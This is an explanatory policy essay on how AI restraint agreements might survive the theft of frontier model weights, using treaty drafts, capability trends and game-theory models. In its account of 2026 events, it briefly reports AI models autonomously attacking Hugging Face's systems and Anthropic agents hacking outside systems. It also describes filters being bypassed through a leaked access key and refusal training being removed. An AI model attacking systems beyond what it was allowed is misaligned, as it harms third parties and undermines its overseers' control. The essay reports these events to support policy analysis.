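# How AI restraint agreements should respond when frontier weights are stolen

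## What is an AI restraint agreement, and why is theft a problem for it?

An AI restraint agreement is a mutual commitment by states or companies to stop, slow or cap the development of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and since the summer of 2026 senior people at the largest AI companies have been asking for something similar. The usual worry is that a member will sign and then secretly train a forbidden model. But an outsider could also break into a member's computers and copy its best model. The members would then have to decide how far their commitments still hold, and the published drafts offer limited help because they deal mainly with cheating and rogue projects.

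### Model weights and how others get hold of them

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called model weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model's answers improve. After training, the numbers stay fixed and determine how the model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the count as hundreds of billions to trillions per model. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

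Weight theft means taking a copy of that file without permission. The owner still has the original, keeps serving customers with it, and may not notice the second copy for some time. The owner has lost exclusivity, and no one can restore it. A thief who returns the file, or deletes it in front of witnesses, may still have another copy.

News reports often describe a model as "copied" when its weights haven't been stolen. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which transfers some of the abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A distiller still has to do its own training run, which someone who steals the weights can skip.

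Unauthorised use differs from theft because the model never leaves the owner's machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the spring of 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access by cancelling a key.

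Deliberately publishing weights is closest to theft in its effects, because a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download cannot recall them either. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts that Chinese developers have embraced such open-weight models. But the owner chooses whether to publish, and publication gives every party the weights at the same time as every outsider. A restraint agreement can prohibit publication, but it can only require good security against theft, since no rule can ensure that a party is never robbed.

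### What the parties would promise

A November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows in some detail what a restraint agreement might involve. MIRI wants governments to halt the race toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council from the start, and other states would join over time. A sister text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead has a council of 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

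The central limit is on the total computation in a training run, counted in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The same training has the same count on a slow computer as on a fast one. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that some existing models exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

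Enforcing a limit on computation requires knowing where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This rule fits the FLOP thresholds reasonably well. The sister text rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them at peak speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both would take longer.

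Chip limits alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year, so they would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. The coalition would respond to states outside the agreement first with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. It would hold in reserve what the sister text calls "protective actions". These measures would all last until researchers could show that they know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

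*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a cap that also starts at 10^24 FLOP but would forbid possessing or using models above it, as well as developing them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises a conditional treaty, under which development pauses when public AI safety institutes find that a model's risks have become unacceptable.

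Theft is a problem for the MIRI design because its main limits govern training. The sister text defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes simply running a copied model. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running already exists, governments have to control inference (the running of trained models) as well as training, and that this takes more invasive measures. Their framework is designed for a halt before such a model exists.

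That may already be too optimistic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July, fear of cyberattacks had pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A training halt signed now would let the parties legally keep models of that class in their data centres, and those are the files most worth stealing. Miotti's rule against possession would leave fewer of them to steal, but companies would have to give up models they already sell.

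### Where things stand in December 2026

Most of the movement since July has come from the companies. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause its model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training after its agents hacked outside systems, according to Nolan (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

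On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

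These steps fall short of a binding restraint agreement, because a company that pauses its own training can restart it at any time, and its rivals have promised nothing in return. Anthropic itself had said in June that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026).

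The two governments are far from that. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue about AI, with a round of talks due in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two met again in Shenzhen in late November and agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

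The incident channel is the part most relevant to theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether a theft would qualify, because Washington and Beijing have not published a list of critical safety incidents. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June includes such a list, and its first item is the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

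No company or government had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by 5 December 2026. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a near miss in September, when researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during a security test. On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies stand at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that level 3 keeps out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government.

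Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report supports that assessment. In it, the company treated state attackers with novel exploits as outside the scope of its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. Given defences at this level, the lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and a government that had done so would have good reason to keep quiet.

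### Theft by an outsider and cheating by a party

Suppose the United States and China have signed something like the MIRI draft, and a third country's intelligence service copies the weights of the best American model. Inspectors check every registered cluster and find no violations. Both parties (the states or companies that have accepted the limits) have kept to the agreement, and the thief never joined it. Yet each party's restraint now achieves less than it did before the theft.

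A party to a restraint agreement gives up further progress partly so that its rivals will do the same, and partly to gain time in which nobody gets close to superintelligence. Cheating destroys the first benefit and usually reduces the second, whereas theft reduces only the second. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt on its own might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. A thief could close most of that gap in the time it takes to copy a file. It would then be at the frontier but not beyond it, and the time the parties had left would be its breakout time, which is how long it needs from that point to build a model above the agreement's limit.

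The remedies also differ. The parties can threaten to match whatever a cheating member builds, and the threat has some force because that member joined to hold the others back. If they carry out the same threat after an outsider's theft, they give up restraint that all of them had kept. The trigger, the event or finding that sets off a response, is also harder to define for theft because no party has crossed a limit.

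Theft and cheating can overlap. A party cheats if it steals weights from another party, or if it builds on weights an outsider gave it to exceed the limit. It is harder to say whether a careless victim has broken the agreement. The conditional treaty that the Existential Risk Observatory proposes would require security audits of developers above its threshold, so a lab that failed an audit and then lost its weights might put its government in breach. Verification also adds some risk of exposure, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

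They also write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that someone builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. They have a covert project in mind, but a theft would force leaders to weigh the same risks, though the parties would have more than those two options.

After a theft, the parties to an agreement can jointly decide to lift or loosen their limits. This is collective resumption, which differs from one party leaving under a withdrawal clause. They can sanction the thief and those who help it with economic, legal or diplomatic penalties. They can contain the stolen model by restricting how widely, how long or on how many chips anyone can run or improve it, or go further and try to disable it. Or they can absorb the theft and keep their limits in place, treating it as a bounded loss, meaning one that harms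 them less than giving up restraint would.

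## What does a thief gain from frontier weights?

Whether the parties can treat a theft as a limited loss depends on what the thief can do with the weights. In an open race, a stolen model is valuable for some months and then falls behind. Under a freeze, when a restraint agreement halts frontier development, it stays valuable for much longer. How much the thief can do with it then depends mostly on the thief's access to chips and on how good the model is at AI research.

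### What the thief can do with the file

The most immediate gain is a finished model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that whoever holds a frontier model's weights can run it, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research first. The thief also escapes the monitoring that many AI companies use to catch misuse, such as customers trying to make biological weapons.

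The thief can also train the model further. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave harmlessly, among other things, during reinforcement learning. A thief gets the results of both stages and can add more reinforcement learning, including training that removes the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

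The gains from that stage can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A thief should expect a smaller gain. OpenAI had its own methods and staff, and a 2026 frontier model has already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the stolen weights probably already include the easiest improvements.

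Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. They accept that nobody can stop people from running weights that are already public, and they aim to prevent large modifications instead. But the limit applies only to parties to the agreement. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, an outsider with 20,000 of these chips would pass the limit in about an hour and a half.

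Finally, a thief can use the model to write training data for other models, which amounts to distillation without the owner's cooperation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in June that Chinese developers who train on American models' answers can improve faster than they would alone. They also use fewer of their own scarce chips, because the American company's data centres produce the answers. A thief has to generate every answer itself, but it can read the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, and no company can cut off its access.

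### What the file leaves out

A thief who steals a weight file doesn't get the chips to run it, or most of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to make better models. Those insights are spread across code, internal documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The weights can reveal some of them, but a thief who wants to build the next model would have to work out the rest.

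Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these insights in some respects more valuable than any single model, because a good training method improves every later generation. They also give figures that suggest how much investment goes into producing a finished model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

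Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI warns that even a few such researchers moving abroad would make programmes there disproportionately more capable. A theft is therefore much more serious if the thief also gets the training code or the help of a defecting researcher than if only the weights are lost.

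### How a freeze keeps a stolen model from ageing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In an open race at that pace, a thief who did not improve a stolen frontier model would fall behind by about 14 points a year.

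A thief's advantage can disappear within months. Suppose a thief had copied OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on its release in December 2025, when it led the index with 155 points. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157. The margins of error overlap, but after seven months the stolen model would have been no better than Kimi K3.

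The same scores give a rough estimate of how much time a theft would save. Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by about five points, or between four and five months of progress at the estimated rate. Moonshot would have gained about that much time by stealing Fable 5's weights, and a developer further from the frontier would have gained more.

Models age this fast because developers use more computation every year and use it more efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of computation achieves each year. Together, these gains would increase effective computation about fifteenfold a year.

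A freeze stops both kinds of growth for the parties. If they all halt at the level of Fable 5, a stolen copy will still be as good as anything they have five years later. It falls behind only when the thief or another outsider builds something better. The date of the theft also matters less. Weights copied a month before the parties sign are as useful to the thief as weights copied a month after, so an undiscovered theft could weaken an agreement from the start.

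However, MIRI notes that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so an outsider who cannot buy replacements will gradually lose computing capacity. A thief in that position has a reason to use the model early.

### How many copies the thief can run

Suppose, for illustration, that the thief has chips with the combined computing power of 20,000 H100s and the parties together have the equivalent of 1,000,000. Suppose also that the model has one trillion weights of one byte each, so the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, which is enough to hold one copy with some left over for running it. The thief can therefore run 1,250 copies at once and the parties can run 62,500, which is 50 times as many. Each copy can handle many requests at the same time, but this is true for both sides, so the ratio stays the same.

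| Illustrative case | Thief's copies | Parties' copies | Thief's copies as a fraction of the parties' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, equal efficiency | 1,250 | 62,500 | 1/50 |
| 100,000 chips, equal efficiency | 6,250 | 62,500 | 1/10 |
| 20,000 chips plus 30,000 rented from other outsiders | 3,125 | 62,500 | 1/20 |
| 20,000 chips, inference three times cheaper for the thief only | 3,750 | 62,500 | about 1/17 |
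| 20,000 chips, inference three times cheaper for everyone | 3,750 | 187,500 | 1/50 |
| 20,000 chips, thief half as efficient | 625 | 62,500 | 1/100 |

Several of these cases could apply to the same thief at different times. It would probably start out running the model less efficiently than the parties, because the weights don't include the owner's software for serving the model. It could then improve, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits so that a copy fits on fewer chips. A thief with 100,000 chips that needed a third as many chips per copy as the parties would run 18,750 copies, or three for every ten of theirs.

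For commercial competition, the ratio matters most. MIRI argues that outsiders without large numbers of chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. A ratio of one to fifty supports this, because the thief could not serve nearly as many customers as the parties.

The ratio is less reassuring where the thief can concentrate on a single task, because most of the parties' chips would be busy with ordinary customers. If the parties devoted 5% of their chips to finding and repairing software flaws, they would have 3,125 copies on that work, while a thief who used every chip to look for flaws to exploit would have 1,250. For some kinds of harm, such as help with designing a pathogen, a handful of copies might be enough. One copy needs 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

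### Breakout time

Breakout time, the time an outsider needs to exceed the agreement's limit, depends heavily on how the agreement states that limit. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, an outsider with 20,000 H100s could exceed it in about 14 hours without stealing anything, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. But a model trained from scratch on so little computation would be much weaker than the ones the parties already have. A more useful measure is the time the outsider needs to build a model more capable than any the parties allow themselves. Scher and colleagues use an even later end point, the creation of superintelligence.

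A second illustrative example shows how theft shortens this interval. Suppose an outsider needs two years to reach the frozen frontier and one more to pass it, for a breakout time of three years. A theft removes the first two years. The remaining year consists of eight months of research and four months of computer time for the final training run. If the stolen model doubles the speed of research, the total falls from twelve months to eight, and if it quadruples the speed, the total falls to six. Faster research alone can't bring the total below four months, because the final training run still takes that long.

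The example may exaggerate the thief's progress in one respect. An outsider that spends two years catching up learns how to train frontier models. A thief avoids the delay but misses that experience, so its first attempt to train a better model might take well over a year.

The four months of computer time could also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year. On that trend, a run that would occupy the thief's chips for 18 months today would take six months if it started in a year and two months if it started in two years. The estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and the trend will continue only if people keep finding improvements. A freeze would ban much of that research among the parties, so later gains would have to come from outsiders or from secret work.

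Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress. MIRI thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power. A stolen model that does AI research well could make that time much shorter.

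### Whether a stolen model can speed up AI research

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to "substantially advance the creation of superintelligence" just by being run. Their draft agreement relies on this, because monitors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell what an existing one is working on. They also recognised that the assumption could fail if a model could automate much of AI development, because it might find more efficient algorithms that would make up for a shortage of chips.

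The models have improved considerably since then. GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, about 12 points below Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures progress by the length of the software tasks the company's models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

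A model's ability to do longer tasks doesn't directly show how much it speeds up research. In a July review of the evidence, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed two estimates of the productivity gain, both based on people's own reports. The document that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview put the gain at about fourfold, and METR's own work put it at about twofold. Anthropic and METR both urged great caution in reading these figures. In a survey in the Anthropic document, only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

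Anthropic also reports that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. METR warns that the amount of code is a poor guide to research output. But Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double individual Anthropic researchers' productivity.

Newer evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for successive models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If AI assistance caused this acceleration, a thief with a frontier model might hope for some of it too.

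The forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and previously unused computing power. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. If gw is right, the improvement came from staff, methods and chips, which a thief lacks.

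Still, an agreement can no longer safely rely on the assumption of August 2025. Even doubling researchers' productivity is a substantial advance, although the model still needs people to direct it. The gain may also grow, since Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing to the discoveries, is possible as early as 2027. If that happens, a freeze that starts after 2027 will leave the parties guarding models that could shorten a thief's breakout time by much more than today's models could.

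How much of this gain a thief would get is uncertain for two reasons. First, the reported figures come largely from skilled people at a leading company with plenty of chips for experiments. A weaker team might get less from the model, or more if the model supplies skills the team lacks. Second, the thief has other models to choose from. If it already uses something like Kimi K3 for research, the theft adds only the difference between that model and the stolen one.

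### Three kinds of thief

A large state with its own chips and AI companies can use stolen weights quickly. It can run many copies, assign them to research and still have chips left for training. But such a state is probably close to the frontier already, and a theft might save it less than half a year, as the comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 suggests. After a freeze, it would soon catch up with the parties even without a theft. Leaving it out of an agreement is therefore a serious problem in any case, and a theft brings that problem on a few months sooner. In the design by Scher and colleagues, both the United States and China are parties, so the largest possible thief would have far fewer chips.

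A small state or firm gains the most capability, because it may have had no prospect of building a frontier model itself. It can use this capability only on a small scale, and its breakout time may still be long because it has few chips and little experience. The nearer danger is that it runs a modest number of copies to do harm, for example in cyberattacks. It can also pass the file on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks the means to use a stolen training method might sell it to someone who has them, and a weight file is at least as easy to sell.

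The size of a thief's operation also affects whether anyone notices it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A thief with 20,000 chips in one place would probably be detected, but one running a few dozen copies on scattered machines might not be.

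A group that publishes the weights needs no chips and may gain nothing for itself, yet it could do the most damage to the agreement. Every outsider gets the model at once, including the large states that can do the most with it. The parties then have to track many breakout times instead of one, and they can no longer remove the threat by dealing with the thief.

People would also keep getting better results from the published model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that even small teams or individuals can afford to use adaptation and prompting techniques to get more out of freely available models. In an open race, users would soon move on to newer releases, but under a freeze the published model could remain the best one available to the public for years. People inside the parties' own borders could run it on clusters too small to require registration.

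## Why might one theft lead the parties to abandon restraint?

A thief with few chips may do little direct harm, but the agreement can collapse if the parties react to the theft by resuming development. They might do so because restraint now gives them less safety or less of an advantage over outsiders. Each might also expect the others to leave and want to leave first. Or a party that never liked the agreement might use the theft as an excuse. A response that addresses one of these reasons can leave the other two in place.

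### Three routes out of the agreement

The parties accept limits partly to gain time, and they have less time if an outsider reaches the frontier. MIRI expects that governments with their own chips may stop complying and join the race if they learn of an outsider's project and doubt that they can stop it. MIRI was describing an outsider that develops its own model, but a thief reaches the frontier sooner.

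A theft can also make leaving the agreement less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, make it harder for anyone to build up a large lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that if espionage works, adversaries may keep pace with an American project to build superintelligence. A party whose best model has just been stolen has reason to doubt that it could keep the next one to itself.

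Parties may abandon the agreement because they expect others to, even when all of them still prefer mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Under some conditions, which the paper labels "Trust", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. Each state's choice then depends on what it believes about the other.

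Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar for two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. They look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is low, perpetual racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are. In one intermediate-risk example, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader would prefer to slow down if its rival did too, but it loses slightly by doing so alone.

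A theft could therefore push the parties from restraint into racing just by making each of them doubt the others, even if they value both outcomes the same as before. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* goes further and argues that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of defecting. That is too pessimistic if the parties can check their suspicions quickly, but it accurately describes the danger in the first days after a theft.

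A party that wants an excuse to leave will probably find one in the treaty text. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allow a party to withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events that caused it to do so. A government could easily cite a weight theft as such an event. Even if an agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, provided that the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the parties have.

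The convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so parties that write a clause about theft into their agreement would find it harder to cite a theft as grounds for withdrawal. Legal arguments may not restrain a determined government, though. As Finke points out, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

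Political arguments for leaving an agreement are already circulating. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacked the idea from the American side. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). After a theft, American opponents of an agreement could say that restraint had let a rival catch up, while Chinese opponents could call any new security rules another attempt to hold China back.

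### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a weight theft appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month story about the near future of AI that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, the best model of OpenBrain, an invented American company. An AI system monitoring network traffic detects the transfer, the company tells the White House, and the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race".

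The American president then authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the weights. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily protected zone. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running to speed up its own research. OpenBrain, now with military and intelligence staff on its security team, has a much better model by March.

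*AI 2027* is a considered forecast, not evidence of how governments behave after a theft. The two countries in it are already racing and have no agreement to lose, whereas under a pact between Washington and Beijing, the same operation would be cheating by a party. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* reuses the Agent-2 theft, but it comes from the same group and adds no independent support. *AI 2027* still offers a plausible order of events, in which retaliation fails and the victim speeds up anyway.

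### A repeated game between two parties

A repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each period, is a simple way to examine how much damage an agreement can withstand. Here, two parties each choose whether to keep their limits or resume development. The table gives the payoff to the party whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | The other party restrains | The other party resumes |
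|---|---|---|
| **This party restrains** | R = 4 | 0 |
| **This party resumes** | T = 6 | P = 1 |

If the parties played only once, each would do better by resuming, regardless of what the other did. It would get 6 instead of 4 if the other held back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other resumed. Both would therefore resume and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back.

Repetition can change this, because a party that resumes today may be worse off later as a result. How much that later loss matters to the party depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth now. With δ = 0.7, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 7 today.

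Suppose both parties restrain until one of them resumes, and then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A party that keeps restraining receives R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A party that resumes alone receives T once and P in every later period, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

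δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. Parties with δ = 0.7 are well above it. Staying is worth 13.3 to each of them, and leaving is worth 8.3.

Now suppose an outsider steals a frontier model, and the theft permanently lowers the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 2 but changes nothing else. A party that resumes alone now gains 4 in the first period instead of 2, and gives up only 1 in each later period instead of 3. The threshold doubles to 0.8. For parties with δ = 0.7, staying is now worth 6.7 and leaving is worth 8.3, so the agreement collapses.

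The parties can prevent this without undoing all the damage. If their response raises R from 2 to 3, the threshold falls to 0.6 and staying is worth 10, so the same parties stay.

| Case | R | T | P | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 |
| After the theft, no response | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| After a response that repairs half the damage | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
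| After the theft, with a lead now worth less | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After the theft, if parties think racing catastrophic | 2 | 6 | −10 | 0.25 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real governments. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Anything that makes mutual restraint less valuable raises the threshold, and partly repairing the damage can be enough to keep the parties in the agreement.

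### Which assumptions matter

The fourth row of the table covers the possibility that the thief may strike again. If that lowers the value of resuming alone from 6 to 4, parties with δ = 0.7 stay in the agreement even without any response to the theft. An agreement could also be designed to lower T. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a later proposal, Plan A, under which computing power built since the deal began would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or both could put new data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

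δ also depends on the length of a period, which is the time the other party takes to notice that someone has resumed and to respond. Suppose a party values a payoff one year from now at half its present worth. Then δ is 0.5 if noticing and responding takes a year, 0.71 if it takes six months, and 0.84 if it takes three months, which is above the threshold even after an unanswered theft. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on the same effect when it argues that an agreement that is easy to abandon can still be stable, because the other side can respond immediately to a detected defection.

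In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, the firms see each other's progress immediately. As long as mutual racing remains a credible threat, restraint can then last if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing, so an R of 2 would be enough. But the paper finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, and that it may fail altogether beyond a certain delay. A theft therefore does more damage to an agreement when inspections are slow.

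Monitoring also costs money, and a theft reduces what the parties are willing to pay for it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that pause together and pay for inspections. In his main example, the pause can hold as long as the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up with the frozen leader in secret. The follower would need 12 months at the start, but that time shrinks as chips accumulate and falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months. Gan does not consider theft by an outsider, but his formula can be used to estimate its effect. If a theft lowered the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.2 in his units and changed nothing else, the minimum catch-up time needed to sustain the pause would rise from 6.89 months to 13.6. Because the follower would need only 12 months even at the start, this 12% loss would be enough to make the pause unsustainable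 from the first day.

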